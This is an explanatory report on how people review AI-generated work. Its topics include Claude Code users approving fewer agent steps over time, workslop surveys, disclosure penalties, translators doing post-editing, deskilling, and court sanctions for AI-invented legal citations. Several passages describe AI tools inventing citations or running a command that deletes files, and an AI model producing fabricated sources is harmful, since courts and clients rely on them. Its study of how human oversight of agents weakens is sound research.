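Some apparent inattention may be a change in how people review. The technology news site The Decoder reported on a February 2026 Anthropic study of Claude Code users, which found that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently switched from approving each step to watching for problems, which may or may not catch more mistakes.

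In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, reviewers were more reluctant to accept AI-written changes without explanation than human-written ones. The difference appeared in all eight kinds of change covered and was about the same whatever the reviewers' experience of code review. But the survey measured experience of reviewing in general, so it could not show whether reviewers stay cautious after reviewing many agent-written changes. In the records that Yu and colleagues studied, approval of agents' changes rose with practice and overtook approval of human-written ones.

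Fewer faults can reach users even when a reviewer's detection rate falls. If an agent's faulty changes drop from ten in 100 to four, while the reviewer's detection rate drops from 60% to 25%, the number of faulty changes that get through drops from four to three.

To distinguish justified trust from habituation, overload and the effect of rarity, someone other than the reviewer would need to measure the share of approved work that is faulty, both early and late. For the 400 reviewers, experts who did not know the dates could examine a random sample of approved changes from the first and last tenths. The reviewers' growing leniency would be reasonable if the share with a serious fault fell from 10% to 5%, but not if it rose to 15%. The stable revert rate at the company that ordered double output is a weak version of this test because it misses undiscovered faults.

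A falling share of faulty approvals would not prove that reviewers were responding to better code, because they might have relaxed anyway while the agents happened to improve. Researchers could test this by giving one group of reviewers an agent that improves and another group an agent that doesn't, without telling either group. If approvals rose equally in both groups, repetition would be the more likely cause.

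The closest existing experiments give little reason to expect people to notice the difference by themselves. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people repeatedly discussed questions with an AI adviser. Participants adjusted their reliance to the adviser's accuracy only when the researchers told them the right answers. Otherwise, an adviser that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Code reviewers learn about some of their mistakes because a bad change may break something their team uses, but a person who approves an agent's commands may not learn about a mistake until they notice, for example, that a file is missing.

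## How does being asked to check or redo AI-made work affect trust between people?

When one person misses a fault in AI-generated work, it often reaches a colleague, who has to find it, repair it or send the work back. The colleague also forms an opinion of whoever passed it on. In 2025 the leadership coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab coined the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move the task forward, such as a polished memo whose reader still can't tell what the sender proposes.

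### What the workslop surveys found

Most of the figures come from two surveys of US desk workers. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* gives the main results of the first, an online survey of 1,150 full-time workers. The researchers described workslop to respondents without using the word, according to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds*. The second survey appears in a later preprint, *Workslop*, and covers a representative sample of 962 workers.

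| | First survey (2025) | Later preprint |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 1,150 | 962 |
| Received workslop | 40%, in the past month | 38% |
| Time recipients lost | nearly 2 hours per incident | 3.4 hours per month |
| Admitted sending it | 18% of those who use AI at work | 52.7% |

The time figures agree if a typical recipient deals with slightly under two incidents a month. Dealing with those incidents takes far less time than the four hours or so a week that people report spending on their own AI output. The shares of people who admitted sending workslop probably differ because the questions were different. The 18% had sent AI content that was "unhelpful, low effort or low quality", while the preprint counted anyone who had sent any amount of workslop.

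BetterUp estimates that workslop costs $186 a month per employee and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. These figures are consistent only if the $186 applies to employees who receive workslop, because $186 a month for all 10,000 would come to about $22 million a year. Even the smaller total overstates what AI adds. Liebscher, one of the researchers, told AB magazine that an incident takes about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had not used AI. By that estimate, AI accounts for only about a sixth of the time, and recipients would have spent the remaining hour and a half or more on the same work anyway.

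The damage to relationships may matter more than the lost time. In the first survey, about half of respondents saw a colleague who sent workslop as less creative, capable and reliable than before, and 22% felt offended. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* (2026) reports that 42% saw the sender as less trustworthy and a third were less willing to work with that person again. The preprint also found that receiving workslop worsened people's mood and made them see colleagues as less reliable collaborators.

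Both surveys rely on incidents that people remembered and had already judged to be bad. Someone who has just recalled a colleague's low-quality AI memo is unlikely to report a higher opinion of that colleague. The surveys miss good AI-assisted work and bad work whose faults nobody noticed. Recipients may also have guessed wrongly that AI wrote something. Axios points out that employees produced poor memos and slide decks long before AI, so some of the resentment may be about careless work in general. The surveys are better evidence that people blame the sender for workslop than that AI has reduced trust between colleagues overall.

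The preprint found that people sent more workslop if they trusted AI highly, had little say over whether to use it, or worked for organisations that encouraged its use. Low psychological safety, meaning that people do not feel safe admitting doubts or mistakes, was also associated with sending more workslop. The researchers call workslop "a management failure" and blame unclear instructions to use AI and overstretched teams, according to Business Report's *The rise of ‘workslop’*. The survey results fit that explanation but cannot confirm it, since careless workers may also be more likely to say that their employer pushed them to use AI.

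### What colleagues expect of the sender

Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) asked about the same exchange without first describing bad work. For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, they surveyed 1,534 knowledge workers at Microsoft in July and August 2026, and included an optional question about good and bad practice "when a coworker uses AI on work that reaches you". The researchers could classify 991 of the answers. Three AI models sorted these using a list of themes that two of the researchers had approved, and a theme counted only if at least two of the models agreed on it. One answer could contain several themes.

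| What respondents mentioned | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The sender should read and verify the work first | 630 | 63.6% |
| The sender should understand it well enough to answer for it | 216 | 21.8% |
| Work the sender skipped falls on the recipient | 187 | 18.9% |
| The sender should challenge the AI instead of deferring to it | 165 | 16.6% |
| Signs that nobody reviewed the text damage trust | 149 | 15.0% |
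| The sender should say that they used AI, and how much | 118 | 11.9% |
| No special disclosure is needed, or not using AI is the lapse | 50 | 5.0% |
| The sender should say what they checked | 48 | 4.8% |
| A rough draft is fine if the sender says that it is one | 17 | 1.7% |
| A "please verify" label hands over the unpaid check | 14 | 1.4% |

These percentages count people who raised a point without prompting, so they probably understate how many would agree with it. Only 10.7% of the employees invited to the survey responded, and the question invited complaints. Microsoft staff also use AI more than most workers, which may make them more tolerant of it or more tired of its misuse.

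Respondents most often expected people to read what they send. One asked about senders who hadn't, "If they didn't take the time to read it, why should I?" About a fifth thought a quick reading was not enough, because the sender should be able to explain the work when questions come up. Some were angriest when a colleague used an AI's answer to argue with them about their own field. One objected to a co-worker who had asked AI for a legal analysis in the respondent's area of expertise and then used it against them.

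When senders do not say what they have checked, recipients look for clues in the text. Some take long dashes, stock phrases and familiar formatting as signs that nobody reviewed it, and trust the sender less. These clues are unreliable, because a person who checked every figure may have left the AI's phrasing alone, and another may have rewritten the opening in their own voice without verifying anything. Several respondents had noticed that stock phrases can be a sign of unchecked work, but that unchecked work can also be polished.

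In the interviews that preceded the survey, people said that trusting a good colleague meant no longer needing to check that colleague's work. AI can make people lose that trust even in colleagues with a good record, as one developer Newman and colleagues interviewed found when reviewing code.

### Agreed and undeclared requests for review

Asking a colleague to review AI-generated work need not strain trust. Professionals have always reviewed each other's drafts, and a pull request is an open request for review. The reviewer knows what they are getting, expects to spend time on it and can ask the author questions. Workslop is AI-generated work that is handed over as if it were finished when it is not. The recipient discovers this partway through and has to do the same checking without having planned for it, usually without credit.

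Telling colleagues that work is AI-made does not mean they have agreed to check it. Among the Microsoft respondents, 14 objected to colleagues who sent AI output without reading it and attached a warning such as "please verify for accuracy". The warning is honest about the state of the work, but it leaves all the checking to the recipient. Another respondent approved of a note saying, roughly, that the work was a quick AI-built prototype, that the sender wanted the recipient's opinion, and that the sender would validate certain parts for the next version. The sender of this note also admits that the work is unfinished, but asks only for an opinion and keeps responsibility for the checking.

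People who assign work can also help by making their expectations clear. One interviewee wanted requesters to say how much thought they expected, for example that a task should take six to eight hours and that AI should supply only the outline. Otherwise, one colleague may treat a summary as a five-minute job for AI while the other expects a considered judgement.

Reviewers have obligations too. One Microsoft respondent complained about colleagues who answer a request for code review by pasting in a generic AI review that the author could have produced alone. The author has to check the AI's comments as well as the code, and still doesn't get a second person's judgement.

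It usually makes sense for the sender to do the first check, because there is one sender and there may be many readers. Suppose a briefing takes half an hour to verify and goes to six people. If the sender verifies it, the team spends half an hour. If every reader does so instead, the team spends three hours. If each reader assumes that someone else has verified it, nobody does. The sender also knows what they asked the AI to do and which documents they gave it. When the sender lacks the knowledge to judge the work, though, it is sensible to ask an expert to review it and to say so at the start.

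### Why admitting AI use does not settle the matter

Most advice on this problem includes disclosing AI use so that readers can decide how closely to look, but disclosure can reduce their trust in the person who makes it. *The transparency dilemma*, by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, reports thirteen experiments with more than 5,000 participants in which people trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who did not. According to Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students' trust in a professor who used AI for grading fell by 16%, investors' trust in firms that disclosed AI in their advertising by 18%, and clients' trust in graphic designers by 20%.

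Schilke and Reimann argue that evaluators see AI use as a departure from the accepted way to do a job, which makes the work seem less legitimate. Disclosing AI use lowered trust even when people said that they had used it only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output. The claim of human review may not have helped because readers had no way of confirming it. Whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory made no difference. The loss of trust was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate.

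Trust fell even further when a third party revealed the AI use. That gives an employee who expects discovery a reason to speak first, and one who expects to get away with it a reason to stay quiet. Suppose disclosure costs a worker 16 points of trust and exposure costs 24. Staying silent then costs less on average as long as the chance of exposure is below two in three. If each document carries a 10% chance of discovery, the chance of having been caught at least once passes that level at the eleventh document. Silence can therefore be the better choice for a one-off email and the worse one as a habit. (The 24 is invented for the example, and the calculation ignores any harm to the person who relies on the document.)

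Many people evidently choose not to say that they used AI. Lockey and Gillespie (2025) report in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* that, in a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, 61% had avoided revealing that they used AI and 55% had presented AI-generated material as their own. Some may have seen no more reason to mention AI than a spelling checker. *The Fabricated Front* (2026), an analysis of 1,250 interviews with professionals about AI, argues that unless disclosure rules take account of who can inspect the work, they will produce compliant statements while the concealment continues. This prediction is based on interviews, and the analysis did not compare workplaces with and without such rules.

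Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) looked at AI use itself in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*. In four experiments with 4,439 people, those who used AI at work expected others to think them less competent and less motivated, and others did. The effect carried over to assessments of job candidates. It is not simply a penalty for needing help, because observers judged AI users more harshly than people who asked a colleague or used other software, according to Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*

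People may say such things in a questionnaire without believing them enough to act on them. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) tested this by paying evaluators for accuracy. Workers scored 20 real profiles of other workers, each showing how accurate the person had been on an earlier job and how much they had relied on AI. They earned more if their scores matched how those people did on a second job. They still gave people lower scores for relying on AI, even though they had done a job themselves in which a manager would see their AI use. Because money was at stake, the lower scores seem to reflect a sincere belief that people who rely on AI will do worse later. That belief may sometimes be right, since accuracy achieved with a lot of AI help is weaker evidence of a person's own skill.

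### Where the penalty shrinks or disappears

Studies of people who routinely use AI have found different results. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) asked engineers at a technology company to review identical code and told some of them that the author had used AI. Those reviewers rated the author's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. But *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves and was close to zero among those who had.

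Butler and colleagues then ran a similar test at Microsoft in late 2025, where nearly 98% of participants used AI to generate code. They had 447 engineers review the same four pieces of code, each randomly labeled in its description as written with or without AI. The label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or the author. The estimated drop in the author's rated competence was 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.31 in the earlier study.

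The label was just one line in a short description, and the researchers did not ask participants whether they had noticed it. At least some had, since reviewers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 comments on code with the label and 7 of 236 on code without it. If every reviewer saw the label, the margin of error rules out a penalty as large as the earlier one, but it does not rule out a penalty of about that size among those who saw the label if a quarter of reviewers missed it. A small penalty or none is still the most likely reading, because the estimate is so close to zero.

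This fits the Microsoft answers on etiquette. Many employees there objected strongly to colleagues who passed on unchecked AI work, but only about one in eight of those who answered brought up a duty to disclose AI use. Of the 50 who rejected special disclosure, some considered AI too ordinary to mention. One wrote, "I think it's irresponsible to not use AI if you have access to it". Others thought the responsibility lay with employers who require and reward AI use, and one admitted to pasting work into AI "because they tell me to". Where nearly everyone uses AI, colleagues learn very little from disclosure and are more interested in whether the sender checked the result.

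Disclosing AI use can even increase trust. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues with the abstracts of research papers. Without a disclosure, readers speculated about whether AI had written the text, while a disclosure settled their suspicions and made the text seem more trustworthy. Readers still gave fully AI-written abstracts the lowest ratings for quality and trust. These results may differ from Schilke and Reimann's because of what readers assume when nothing is disclosed. A disclosure is bad news to readers who presume that a person did the work, but it can reassure those who already suspect AI that the author is honest.

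The amount of detail in a disclosure also affects trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, an experiment with 40 news readers, a detailed account of AI use lowered trust but a one-line note did not. Both led readers to check sources more often. A short notice may therefore serve its main purpose of making readers look more carefully without much harm to the writer's reputation. But a small study of news readers is weak evidence for a workplace rule, and a one-line note would not satisfy the Microsoft employees who wanted to know which claims the sender had checked.

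Schilke and Reimann say in a University of Arizona article that it is unclear whether the penalty will fade as AI spreads. The Microsoft result suggests it can fade among software engineers. That is weak evidence about students, clients or patients, who may use AI every day and still want a person to grade their essay or read their scan.

### Managers, juniors and peers

Fortune (2025) reported from the first survey that most workslop passes between peers, but managers also send it to their staff and employees send it to their bosses. A manager who receives a careless AI draft can ask for a better one, but an employee who receives one from a manager may find it safer to fix it quietly, and the manager then doesn't learn how many hours this took. Trust can suffer without any visible dispute, although the surveys of workslop don't measure this directly.

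Rank also affects how people judge work. In the experiment by Butler and colleagues, each piece of code was labelled with its author's title, either the company's entry level or "Principal", a senior grade. Reviewers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it was labelled as a junior's, and considered the author less skilful. The reviewers' own rank made no significant difference. The effect on the author's perceived competence was modest, at 0.18 standard deviations, and the label did not change how many comments reviewers left or whether they would recommend the author for a job.

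Field data show a larger gap. In an earlier study of more than two million code reviews at Google, senior engineers had about 62% lower odds than junior engineers of getting strong pushback, after the researchers controlled for features of the code change. Part of this gap may exist because senior engineers write better code or take on different tasks. Butler and colleagues estimate very roughly that bias in judging identical work explains a third of it.

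In the seniority experiment, the AI label did not increase the penalty for being junior. In practice, junior employees may still have more to lose from sending unchecked AI work, because colleagues who know little about a person rely on rank to judge them. They may blame haste for a senior colleague's confusing memo but see the same memo from a newcomer as a sign of incompetence. The experiment supports the general idea that rank affects how people judge work, but it did not test careless work.

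### Asking colleagues for help

AI may also reduce how often colleagues voluntarily check each other's work. Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, asked 248 US knowledge workers to imagine preparing a presentation due the same day. Each read ten short scenarios, most of which involved AI, and rated how much they would value, seek and use a particular colleague's feedback. On a five-point scale, their intention to ask for help was 0.24 points lower in the scenarios where they had used AI.

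The drop was largest for brainstorming, at 0.41 points, followed by proofing, at 0.26. Proofing here meant getting feedback on the work itself, so people who had an AI's comments felt less need for a colleague's review. The drops were small and statistically uncertain when people wanted reassurance about their judgement or were looking up information. It made no significant difference whether the AI had assisted with the task or done all of it, or whether it knew the company's internal documents.

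Whether colleagues could see the AI use mattered more. In some scenarios the person used AI privately, and in others they used it in a shared workspace where colleagues could read the exchange. Participants' intention to ask for help was 0.31 points higher with the shared workspace. They explained that a colleague would already have the context, know about the AI use and see that they had tried to solve the problem first. Open use avoids some of the awkwardness of disclosure, though Chow and colleagues warn that making all AI use visible has drawbacks.

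The participants reported what they intended to do in imagined situations, and the researchers chose them because they used AI often and did not distrust it. The effect is modest, and asking colleagues less is sometimes a benefit. An expert who no longer has to keep answering the same factual question may have more patience for a difficult one. Still, half of the workers in Lockey and Gillespie's much larger survey said they used AI instead of collaborating with colleagues, so this apparently happens outside the laboratory too.

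Managers were more inclined to ask for help than other staff. Junior employees scored about half a point lower than the 21 participants who described themselves as managers, and senior non-managers scored about 0.4 points lower. The group of managers is small, and their work may involve more decisions that need another person's view. If the difference is real, junior employees, who most need to learn from colleagues, are among those most likely to take their questions to AI.

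Colleagues may also become less willing to help. Wu and Jiao (2026), in *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour*, surveyed 375 people twice and found that the more they perceived a co-worker as working with AI, the less they helped that person. The link was partly explained by people seeing the co-worker as lazy or, more strongly, as using AI to avoid responsibility for the result. Both interpretations were more common when the person's work and the AI's were closely entangled, presumably because it was harder to tell who had done what. A follow-up experiment with written scenarios tested the same interpretations and people's willingness to help.

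The fear that people will avoid responsibility explains why the Microsoft respondents cared so much about senders answering for their work. Helping a colleague check an AI draft is risky if the colleague might later blame the AI or the helper for a mistake. A sender who says "I have checked the figures and the error is mine if they are wrong" removes part of that risk, while one who only discloses using AI does not.

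### Does checking someone's work signal distrust?

The evidence so far concerns people who receive poor work, but the person whose work gets checked may also feel slighted. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) reports an experiment on a simplified version of this situation, in which an agent chose how much effort to provide and a principal benefited from it. The principal could require a minimum level of effort before the agent chose. Most agents did less when the principal set a minimum than they would have done without one. Most of those who reacted badly said they took the requirement as a sign of distrust.

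Whether control helps the principal depends on how strict it is. Suppose an agent would freely provide 20 units of effort. A required minimum of 5 might offend her enough that she provides only 10, so the principal would get less effort by imposing it. A minimum of 30 would get 30 however she felt about it. In *Distrust* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2004), an earlier version of the study, most principals set no minimum, and on average they got more effort than those who set one.

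Later work makes the effect look less dependable. In *Hidden Costs of Control*, Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010) repeated the experiment three times with 364 participants, using the low and medium levels of control. Their results largely conflicted with the original findings. The hidden costs were mostly small, and the players ended up in relationships with little trust. Different groups of students evidently react to control differently, so there is no good reason to assume that employees everywhere will resent a check.

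A review should provoke a milder reaction than the minimum did in the game. The minimum restricted the agent's freedom and gave her nothing in return, whereas a reviewer may catch an error that would have embarrassed the author. With AI-generated work, both people can also attribute the need to check to the AI, at least if the author has not claimed the work as entirely their own. An expert who wrote most of a report by hand may take it less well when a colleague asks which parts came from AI.

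The principal in the game also chose whether to control a particular agent, so the agent could take that choice as a sign of the principal's opinion of them. People can infer much less from a rule that applies to everyone. If a team requires a second person to read every client report, a review doesn't reflect on the author, and a team member can ask for one without admitting weakness. If a manager starts rereading one employee's reports after hearing that she uses AI, the employee has good reason to wonder what the manager thinks of her, even though the reading is the same.

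## What does checking do to the checker, and who answers for a missed error?

People whose jobs shift from making work to checking it usually keep the same title and clients. But a translator who used to write sentences now corrects a machine's, and a programmer who used to write functions now reads an agent's. The work feels different and may pay less, and after some years the person may be worse at it. When an error gets through, clients, courts and employers turn to the checker.

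### Mental fatigue

Bedard, Kropp and colleagues surveyed 1,488 US workers for *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026), asking about exhaustion from using or supervising AI tools beyond one's mental capacity. Among those who use AI at work, 14% said they had experienced it, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). Some described a mental fog or a buzzing that made them step away from their computers.

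Supervision seems to be the tiring part of working with AI. According to Fortune (2026), workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight, such as reading and interpreting text written by a language model, reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Handing an administrative task to an agent counted as low oversight. Of the workers with brain fry, 34% intended to leave their employer, compared with 25% of the others.

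The same survey found that people who used AI to replace routine or repetitive tasks had lower burnout scores, although their mental fatigue was no lower. BCG, whose staff took part in the research, adds in its summary, *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, that this works when the change leaves time for creative activities. Lower burnout without lower fatigue would make sense if dull tasks wear people down over months but also give them a rest during the day. An analyst who no longer formats tables may like her job better but go home more tired, because all her remaining work calls for judgement.

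These differences are modest, and they may not all come from AI. People with demanding jobs probably supervise more AI output and would be more tired anyway. The survey also relies on workers to judge their own fatigue.

### Translators who correct machines

Translators have more experience of this change than people in most other professions. Since about 2016, when neural machine translation became widely available, agencies have increasingly asked them for "post-editing", which means correcting a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch. *Translators' Work-Related Quality of Life Survey Report 2025* (Sakamoto, Van Laar and colleagues, 2025) is based on answers from 381 members of the Institute of Translation and Interpreting, a UK professional body, in the summer of 2024. Post-editing made up 23.5% of their work on average. A third did none, and 18% did it for more than half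 of their working time.

On a five-point scale, respondents rated the statement "I enjoy doing post-editing work" 2.36 on average, below the neutral score of 3. The more post-editing people did, the less they felt that their work used their skills, and this was the strongest of the negative associations. Those who did more also reported worse relations with agencies and clients, less control over their work, weaker contact with other translators and lower general wellbeing. Yet they rated machine translation as more useful than other translators did and had a more positive attitude to technology.

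Pay is part of the complaint. Agencies pay less for post-editing because they expect it to take less time. If an agency pays 60% of its usual rate, the translator earns as much per hour only if correcting the draft takes at most 60% of the time that translating would. If the draft is poor and correcting it takes 90% of the time, her hourly income falls by a third. The agency fixes the rate in advance, so she bears the risk of a bad draft from a machine she didn't choose. Translators who did more post-editing were less likely to feel fairly paid. Across the whole survey, a little over a quarter felt their pay was fair, and about half felt it was unfair.

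Sakamoto and colleagues describe these associations as effects of post-editing, but a survey at one point in time can't establish that. Translators with fewer direct clients have less control over their work and feel less fairly paid, and they are also more willing to take post-editing, perhaps because they depend on agencies. Poor terms could explain some of the dissatisfaction. The institute's own account of the findings (ITI, 2026) fits this explanation: translators with steady work and fair, transparent arrangements reported better job satisfaction.

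Bowker and Rodrigues (2026), in *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, surveyed members of Quebec's professional association at the end of 2025. Most respondents said their work was shifting towards post-editing. Of the 197 who answered a question about leaving the profession because of AI, 29.4% were thinking of it, 52.8% were not and the rest were undecided. Asked how they felt about AI in translation, 44% had mixed feelings, and slightly more were positive than negative.

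Both surveys reached mainly experienced translators, many with more than twenty years in the profession. They left out anyone who had already quit, so they may understate the harm. Beginners may also see things differently. In the UK survey, willingness to take on post-editing started to decline after about ten years' experience, perhaps because newer translators have never known the profession without it.

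### Losing the skill that checking needs

Bainbridge's warning that unused skills fade applies to experts who stop practising and to beginners who never get the practice. The best-known evidence about experts comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to point out polyps on the screen, and looked only at examinations that doctors did without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards.

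A fall of six points is large for doctors who had each done thousands of examinations, and the researchers suggested that regular use of AI had made them less attentive when they worked without it. Critics pointed out that the centres also did many more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may just have been busier. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the patients in the two periods may have differed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over years. Doctors who expect a prompt may look less carefully when none comes, and that habit could disappear as quickly as it formed. To tell whether the doctors had lost skill or were only paying less attention, researchers would have to keep the workload constant and retest the same doctors after some weeks without AI.

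AI may also keep beginners from building skills in the first place. Trainee translators used to learn on general and straightforward texts, which clients now give to machines. In Quebec, a translation degree counts towards certification only if it includes a supervised work placement. Of the 48 respondents able to supervise one, 13 were no longer willing because of AI and another ten were less willing, while 18 were as willing as before and seven were more so. These numbers are small, and some reluctance may come from a shortage of work. But the profession may be training fewer people who could become the good checkers it now needs.

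This loss of skill is not inevitable. In the trial by Bednar and colleagues, law students who had used AI for a first synthesis of the law later did better than the other students at work done without it. They still had to work with the material themselves, which a junior employee who only approves finished drafts may never do. In the medical experiments, inexperienced radiologists were much more likely than very experienced ones to follow a wrong suggestion. A firm that saves money by giving beginners only checking to do may therefore be assigning that work to the people least able to do it.

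### Responsibility without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the reputation of the system and the organisation behind it. Two of her cases are the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both, operators made mistakes after the technology confused them or suddenly returned control to them, and public accounts focused on those mistakes.

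The idea extends Woods's double bind, in which a user has responsibility without real authority, by asking who benefits from the arrangement. But the person who takes the blame isn't always a scapegoat. It also matters whether that person had the time, information and authority to find the fault. Elish's description fits a developer who approves a command that deletes his files, when the prompt never showed which files the command would affect. It also fits a reviewer whose employer doubles her queue and then holds her to the old standard.

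Deloitte's refund to the Australian government fits the idea of a moral crumple zone less well. The firm chose to use AI, could have looked up every source, sold the report under its own name and returned part of its fee. The case would have been much closer to a moral crumple zone if Deloitte had kept the whole fee and publicly blamed a junior employee for the invented sources.

### What happens to lawyers who file invented citations

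Court decisions are the best public record of people answering for AI's errors. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions worldwide in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had reached 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026. The database covers only what courts notice and write about, and Charlotin warns in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the number of fake citations in filings is necessarily larger.

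Many of these cases don't involve lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the database's entries on October 12. Of 1,492 US entries, 885 concerned people representing themselves and 587 involved a lawyer. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587, about one in five. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reported 284 decisions in Canada. For England and Wales, Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes a search of published judgments by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism.

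| Record | Counted up to | Decisions | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, everyone (Robert) | Nov 23, 2026 | 2,334 | no total |
| US, lawyers (Vaquill) | Oct 12, 2026 | 587 | 116 professional sanctions |
| Canada, everyone (Droit-inc) | Nov 4, 2026 | 284 | 23% severe, 42% warnings, 35% none recorded |
| England and Wales, 2026 only (Bot Mutiny) | Nov 26, 2026 | at least 25 | no total |

The English count is broader than the others because it includes undisclosed AI use and AI-written witness statements. In one case, a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement that would bring the highest sentence and make the judge weep. The officer lost a frontline role, which was fair because the officer controlled both the request and the use of the answer.

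The worldwide count may be slowing. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the slowdown mostly to better AI models, but recent quarters also tend to look low because decisions take time to find. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, 944 of the 2,334 cases date from before 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 at the end of December 2025, which would mean Charlotin has since added more than 200 older cases. Canada's count is still rising, from 104 decisions in 2025 to 146 in the first nine months of 2026.

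Penalties vary widely. Vaquill found a dollar amount in 158 of the US entries involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000. These amounts include both fines and awards of the other side's legal fees. A federal judge in Mississippi fined four lawyers $8,000 in total and barred two of them from her district's court for two years. She warned about the risk of acting as a "rubberstamp" when serving as local counsel, as *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported.

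In the most severe case, the client lost more than the lawyer who failed to check. According to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), 14 of the 60 cases cited in a brief in a New York trademark dispute did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. After the court questioned him, he filed two more documents with invented cases. The judge found that he had acted in bad faith and entered a default judgment against his client, who lost without a ruling on the merits. The lawyer later had to pay the other side's attorney $38,877.59. He could have found every fake case by looking up the citations, which the client could hardly have done.

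Few of these lawyers fit Elish's description, because verifying a citation takes little effort and is within their control. US courts also punish lawyers for what they do after someone finds the error. Vaquill reports that one federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming.

The idea does help explain who escapes blame. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed fabricated quotations. When told, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally but spared the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The policy protected the firm although it had not prevented the error. Courts have good reason to be more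 lenient with careful firms, but training records are weak evidence that a firm gave its lawyers time to check. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 US cases and found that 90% of the law firms involved were solo practices or small firms, where there may be nobody else to check the work.

Toolmakers are rarely held responsible for the cases their products invent. National Magazine (2026), a Canadian legal publication, argues that every institutional response so far has targeted the humans and left out the AI companies. Courts would often struggle to hold those companies responsible, since about four in five of the US entries involving lawyers do not identify the tool. Shifting responsibility entirely to toolmakers would also weaken lawyers' reason to check, and a lawyer can check one brief far more reliably than a company can guarantee every answer.

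*AI Debt* (2026) argues that some people end up repairing other people's unchecked AI work, and judges are among them. According to Droit-inc, Marie-Anne Paquette, chief justice of Quebec's Superior Court, said that documents from people representing themselves had become better written but contained more fictitious references, which the courts now have to check one by one.

### What the law requires of a human check

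A lawyer's duty to check follows from signing the document. European law goes further for automated systems that make or shape decisions about people, and requires organisations to arrange human oversight. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them, INNOQ's *Article 14* explains. Overseers must be able to understand the system, step in and override it, and providers must enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as support, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*.

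These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit, education and law enforcement. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts, they will apply from August 2, 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that both dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. Even after those dates, Article 14 will not cover most of the work that office staff check, such as a market report or an ordinary pull request.

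The requirement to make people aware of automation bias is probably the weakest part. Research on automation gives little reason to think that knowing about the bias prevents it. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and does not adequately address the system's design and the conditions of its use, which also cause the bias. A recruiter with 300 applications to review by Friday may know about automation bias and still follow the AI's ranking. The same amending law weakened the general duty to train staff. According to Mondaq's *The EU AI Act*, companies once had to "ensure" that employees understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures that support this.

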